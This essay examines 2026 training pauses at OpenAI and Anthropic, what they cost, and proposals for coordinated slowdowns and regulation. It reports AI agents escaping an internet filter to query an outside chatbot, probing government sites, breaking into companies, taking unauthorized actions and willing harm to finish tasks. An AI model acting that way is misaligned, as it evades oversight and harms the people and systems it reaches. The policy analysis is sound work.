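In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two months later, the company unilaterally paused some of its work.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré,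 2026) reported that it was slowing both the development and release of new models.

A pause gives a company time to investigate, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on what it finds. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, six days after the big training run restarted. According to Rodriguez, the people testing Astra had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Within a week, OpenAI was asking for outside intervention to slow the industry (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Altman then told staff he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival developers, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

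OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it began after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run, the agency reported, and by 25 September had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, such as running code or browsing the web. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI kept selling the models it had already released, and promised to resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

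On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. This is the clearest sacrifice of the three because OpenAI gave up a planned launch.

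In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company decided on it without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. The pause is some evidence that a company will sometimes move first, although an agent had just escaped OpenAI's controls.

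### Anthropic's pauses and its November delay

Anthropic announced its first training pause on 31 August. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes the company as the second of the leading developers to reveal one. For several weeks it had stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

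The company blamed its July break-ins and the British test partly on poor operational security. It also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and, at the same time, had pre-training researchers work on security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting certain security conditions. This is better than a fixed end date because a team can't wait out the pause, though Anthropic still decides whether the conditions have been met.

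Later in the year Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause delayed some launches but didn't stop all of them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't started to train, though some press reports, including Johnson's, treated it as a hold on the release of a finished model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirms that customers keep everything they already have. The delay will affect them only by making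 the next generation arrive later.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Many came from the teams that make models more capable. According to Mathur, the company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* made the fair point that moving staff is a further sacrifice on top of the delay.

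Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, which sets it apart from the earlier pauses at both companies. He also says Anthropic will extend the delay if security and alignment aren't good enough by January.

However, the delay sets research back by less than six weeks. UA.News reports that Amodei admitted smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A run that starts in January can also use whatever the researchers discover in December. Anthropic had recently been short of computing power, so it had other uses for the chips.

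### What restraint cost

Neither company has published the cost of its pauses in dollars. Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly" and OpenAI refers to a competitive cost, but both have reasons to emphasise the sacrifice, since doing so makes them look responsible and supports their argument that rules should also bind their rivals. Anthropic's prospectus warns of such losses but gives little idea of their size.

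Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. If the next Claude would raise that by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would lose the company roughly $0.8 billion, or 5% of a quarter's revenue. If it would raise revenue by half, the loss would be roughly $3.9 billion. Customers who leave during the delay and don't return would add to the loss.

A company that pauses a training run can also earn money from the chips the run would have used. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its computing power. A company that is turning customers away can serve more of them during a pause, so its revenue may even rise. This makes short-term revenue a poor measure of what the company gives up by pausing. There are also few public figures for how much computing power developers have moved to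 safety work.

Revenue kept growing at both companies. But a model that missed a month of training in August might not have reached customers until winter anyway, so autumn sales can't show how much revenue the pause cost. Anthropic's November delay will affect sales even later.

Investors didn't seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's shares were up 8% on the day of Amodei's essay. But one day's movement is very weak evidence, especially because the shares had been trading for only six days before that, too few to establish how they normally move, and Anthropic published a notable cryptography result on the same day.

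### Did rivals gain, and did anyone follow?

Rivals kept launching models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Google launched its Gemini 4 models in October and November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was holding back some of its own launches. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claims the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. A model that good could have won Google customers from both companies. But Google must have been developing these models long before its rivals paused, so it would probably have launched them anyway.

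In Li Gan's model, when one company slows down, the others slow down somewhat too. Google's launches show no sign of this, but they are weak evidence about the pace of its research.

Companies copied some practices from each other. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators need desks and access to the systems, but they delay a launch only if they find a problem and the company acts on it. It is harder to find a company that slowed down because another had. Anthropic revealed its first pause two weeks after OpenAI revealed one, but Anthropic had its own break-ins to deal with. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A Meta model had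 also broken into another company in August, according to KTVU's list of incidents. When Amodei announced the six-week delay, OpenAI responded within hours by proposing common standards rather than a delay of its own.

Most of the 2026 pauses therefore look like reactions to a company's own accidents or alarming test results. thezvi makes the related point that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. Even so, the pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop part of its work for several weeks without an obvious commercial disaster. They don't show that it could stop for six months, or that it could do so while every rival carried on at full speed.

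### The limits companies put on their own restraint

Both companies have written exceptions into their safety policies in case rivals don't hold back. OpenAI's exception, added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez summarises the exception as permission to cut corners because someone else has, but leaves out these conditions.

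The exception makes some sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm. It makes much less sense for theft or loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. The last condition also may not require much care, since OpenAI only has to be more careful than the least careful developer.

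Anthropic added its exception later, in February 2026, when it rewrote a 2023 policy that had committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If it is well ahead, it still expects to delay dangerous work until it either has a strong argument that the danger is under control or no longer has a significant lead.

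The usual argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead. That worry is reasonable, and Anthropic might have broken the old promise when it mattered. But the new policy removes the obligation to pause when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut its testing. It also gives every close rival a reason to expect Anthropic to keep going.

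Nine months later Anthropic delayed its pre-training run anyway, even though it had close rivals and its policy probably didn't require a delay. The decision was voluntary, so Anthropic could decide against a delay next time. Johnson reads Amodei's essay as a signal that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it and that it meant the delay to prompt others to call for a larger halt.

Both companies also make a more sweeping promise to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would give up superintelligence rather than lose human control. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong. A promise to stop is hard to rely on unless the company also says what evidence would make it stop and who besides its own executives would judge that evidence.

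## What companies and governments can do together

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, but not if they have to slow down too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. A simple game shows how each one works.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend two months testing a model. If both test, each earns 10. If both skip the tests, each earns 6, because accidents put customers off. If only one tests, it earns 4 and the other earns 12.

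| Factor | What changes in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other is likelier to test | Outside evaluators confirm that both have run their tests |
| Shared upside | The 10 rises | Hospitals start buying AI once the whole industry has a good record |
| Low exposure | The 4 rises | A government promises to buy from a company that launches late because it tested |
| Low advantage | The 12 falls | Customers switch easily, so a two-month lead wins few of them for long |
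| Shared downside | The 6 falls | An accident at either company would make the government shut down both |

With these numbers the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone won't lead developers to test. Trust can matter if the payoffs change. For example, if the payoff for not testing while the rival tests falls from 12 to 9, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a developer does better to test if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test.

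A common rule can work even if developers don't trust each other. If a government fines a developer 3 for skipping the tests, testing earns it 1 more than skipping, whatever its rival does, so both developers test and earn 10 each instead of 6. But if inspectors catch only half the offenders, the average fine falls to 1.5 and skipping is again more profitable.

### Shared standards and outside evaluators

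Rival developers already cooperate in small ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation such as testing each other's models, reporting near misses to each other and pooling computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both, announced an information-sharing agreement that March, though Felstead notes that few details are public.

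In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposes a more demanding arrangement, in which developers would agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be how well people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words.

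The idea builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself sees problems with perplexity as a measure, because it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold while its models became much better at solving problems. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

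A standard also needs somebody to check that companies follow it. In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. METR has used this kind of access to learn something outsiders could hardly have worked out from product launches. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

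Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. In Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), David Strom argues that Anthropic has so many personal and financial ties to the AI safety movement that its "outside" auditors would be associates. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Such ties don't prove bias, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluators can expect this criticism. A law could address much of it by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and charging every developer for them.

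### Tests that can stop a model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or licensed private firms could run the tests. The government could block a dangerous model or withdraw it after release.

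Testing a model before release may change little if the government can't block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release but couldn't stop one. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by being slow. The Institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

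If products can't launch until an agency finishes reviewing them, understaffing delays useful products. American drug regulators had this problem until 1992, when Congress let them charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Typical review times fell by about half over the next decade. But the same reform set deadlines, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Extra staff can speed up reviews without making them less rigorous, but deadlines may make them less rigorous.

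Amodei's November plan goes further than his June one. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before letting staff use it, and the authorities could block either step, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A check just before public release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a company could easily game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

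### Limits on pace

A limit on pace slows every developer, even one whose models pass every test. Amodei's November plan would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.

Few companies would accept such a long wait alone, since it is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic set itself. If every developer has to wait, none gains on the others. In Li Gan's model, a common rule reduces the danger far more than one company's restraint does.

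OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreed cap on how much frontier capability could grow each year, along with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the law directly cap the risk that each company creates, for example at less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Auditors would estimate that risk. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to use safer methods even if they needed ten times the computing power. AI Futures Project concedes that the scheme would take longer to prepare and be hard to run well.

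Even if auditors could measure such a risk, the example cap would be very loose. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 45%.

A slower pace also delays whatever good the next models would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But delaying a model by three months doesn't necessarily delay a cure by three months. By his estimate, drugs typically take 7–8 years to get through American or European regulation, so quicker trials could save patients much more time than they would lose to the wait. The delay matters more for benefits that arrive with the model itself, such as better diagnosis or fewer flaws in software.

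### Liability, fees and shared gains

Liability and fees leave the decision to developers but make them pay for more of the harm they cause. Amodei wants any federal law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company that obeyed every AI rule could still have to pay if it was careless. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. thezvi agrees with both positions and with Amodei's view that liability alone isn't enough.

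*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes an independent intermediary that would find developers whose data, chips or designs complement each other and arrange for them to share. The intermediary would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety research. By making launches safer, that research would shrink Tan's "suicide region", where companies launch at an expected loss because coming second would be worse.

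Suppose two developers could gain a total of $10 billion by sharing. Finding the right match, writing the contract and checking on each other would cost them $12 billion, so they don't try. If an intermediary does all this for $4 billion, each developer gains $3 billion. Developers that later bypassed the intermediary would lose access to future deals.

However, sharing also makes both developers faster, which leaves less time for safety research, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra harm expected from the deal. If a deal worth $10 billion to the developers adds half a percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee is $5 billion and they still gain. If it adds two points, the fee is $20 billion and they won't sign. Blocking such a deal is the right result, but it means the safety fund gets no money when the danger is greatest. Kapelko has to assume a steady flow of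 deals to prove that the region eventually closes. The scheme can also backfire if too much of the research it funds makes models more capable.

Companies could also promise to share the gains from coming first. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and is close to building AGI first. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Both ideas make coming first less important, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. A windfall clause would be easier to enforce because a court can check a company's accounts.

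### What anyone has agreed to do

The proposals and agreements of 2026 contain few obligations.

| Date | Event | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI company staff publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic promised to let in evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise |
| 25 September | The United States announces AI talks with China | Both governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel for reporting incidents |
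| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | They accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's statement | Anthropic set itself a delay and a 14-day wait; OpenAI added no new pause |

The July letter says that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 staff at leading AI companies signed it, asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary. The letter did not commit them to slowing down, which made it easier for competitors to sign.

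President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The talks with China set no limit on what either country may build. The American government called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue".

Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) cites a New York Times report that in early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Pausing work on one dangerous subject gives up much less than a general slowdown, and because the request went to both companies, neither would fall behind the other by agreeing. However, the NSA also breaks codes,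 so it has its own reasons for wanting to see such research first.

### Competition law

Rival AI companies that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. Under America's Sherman Act of 1890, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a deal to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

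A safety motive might not make such a deal legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Judges also have reason to be suspicious of joint research. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a cooperation agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

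The risk of breaking competition law may already discourage cooperation. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In June, Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Competition law makes it more likely that the pledge never has to be kept, since the companies can't safely meet to agree on terms.

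Lawyers have proposed several remedies:

- **A waiver.** Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for one that would let developers discuss joint limits on pace.
- **A safe harbour in law.** Congress already gives some joint research projects partial protection, which it could extend to agreements on pace.
- **Official guidance.** Another piece in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge honest safety work by the rule of reason. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024.

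Guidance is the quickest remedy but the weakest, because private parties could still sue. The Defense Production Act is a useful American precedent for a waiver. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out agreements under government supervision. Officials used it during the covid-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. A similar waiver for AI could let companies discuss tests and the pace of development while still forbidding them to discuss prices.

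Governments can also avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other, and American law generally lets them lobby for that law together.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A sceptic could answer with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

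Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of supporting regulation that would raise his rivals' costs. If only one company accepts evaluators, it bears an extra burden, but if the government then requires them for everyone, its rivals' costs rise too. Il Foglio borrows Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol, one for profit and the other on principle, and argues that Anthropic is both.

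The leading AI developers do have a commercial interest at stake. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said Chinese models with published weights could undermine the leading developers' business. Altman has admitted that some people may be using genuine risks, knowingly or not, to argue for keeping AI in the hands of a few companies.

But a sincerely cautious company would ask for the same thing. In the testing game, a developer that wants to test but would fall behind if it tested alone should lobby for a rule that also covers its rival. So we can infer little about a company's motive from its request, and it makes more sense to look at who would gain from each rule.

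Paperwork and audits favour large companies because much of the expense is fixed. A $5 million audit hardly matters to a company that spends $1 billion training a model, but it could ruin one that spends $10 million. A threshold can exempt the smaller company, and Amodei's proposals cover only developers at or near the frontier. A limit on pace could even help smaller rivals catch up, because the leaders would have to wait. The danger of regulatory capture is greatest if regulators later lower the threshold, or if the largest companies write the tests.

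### Developers outside the rule

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to half of that lead with each new generation. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American research would continue with older models and Chinese developers would have less new American work to copy. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, and both want tighter controls on chips to protect it.

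Those controls make it harder to win China's agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America keeps it short of chips.

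The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that supports part of the Chinese objection. When a leader pauses, a follower may be tempted to sprint past it. In the model, that temptation ends if the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if it gets fewer chips. Sharing evidence of accidents with China might therefore do more to encourage restraint than export controls. Amodei can fairly reply that chip controls still limit how far a follower can get if it sprints.

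Competing countries can also share an interest in some limits. Amodei's essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A pandemic would harm both countries, so neither would give up much by agreeing to the ban.

Verification gets harder at the higher levels. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't reliably detect, and that later treaties limited missiles because satellites could count them. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

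Countries have sometimes accepted foreign inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out of its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. AI evaluators would need to see much more than what leaves the building, including research that a government may regard as a military secret. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders with access can estimate a developer's pace, but Anthropic had invited METR in.

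A rule could require developers to test models before publishing the weights, but only in countries that enforce it. If a Chinese developer published the weights of the kind of model that American law had kept off the market, anyone with enough chips could run it. A common rule among American companies would still have delayed that access, giving software companies time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare for attacks.
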